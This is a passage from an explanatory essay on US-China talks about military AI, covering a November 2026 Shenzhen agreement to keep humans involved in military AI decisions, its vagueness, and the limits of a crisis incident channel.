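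The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" by itself. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's side of the conversation more vaguely, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

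In some ways this was a smaller step than the one Xi took with Joe Biden in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and the White House put it in writing. The new understanding covers many more weapons, but nobody has defined a "major" action or said what involvement means, so a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

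These contacts are evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that treating AI as a race rules out cooperation. Trump kept talking about beating China while they took place, and his administration tightened chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition."

But the two governments have cooperated only where it wouldn't slow either of them down. An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and human control of weapons could reduce the risk of an unintended war. Neither addresses the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because neither gives developers more time to make their models safe.

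The channel will also work only if officials use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. If an AI system from one country caused serious damage in the other, officials in the first country would have to admit it within hours to a rival that might use the admission against them. Nothing the two governments have published requires this.
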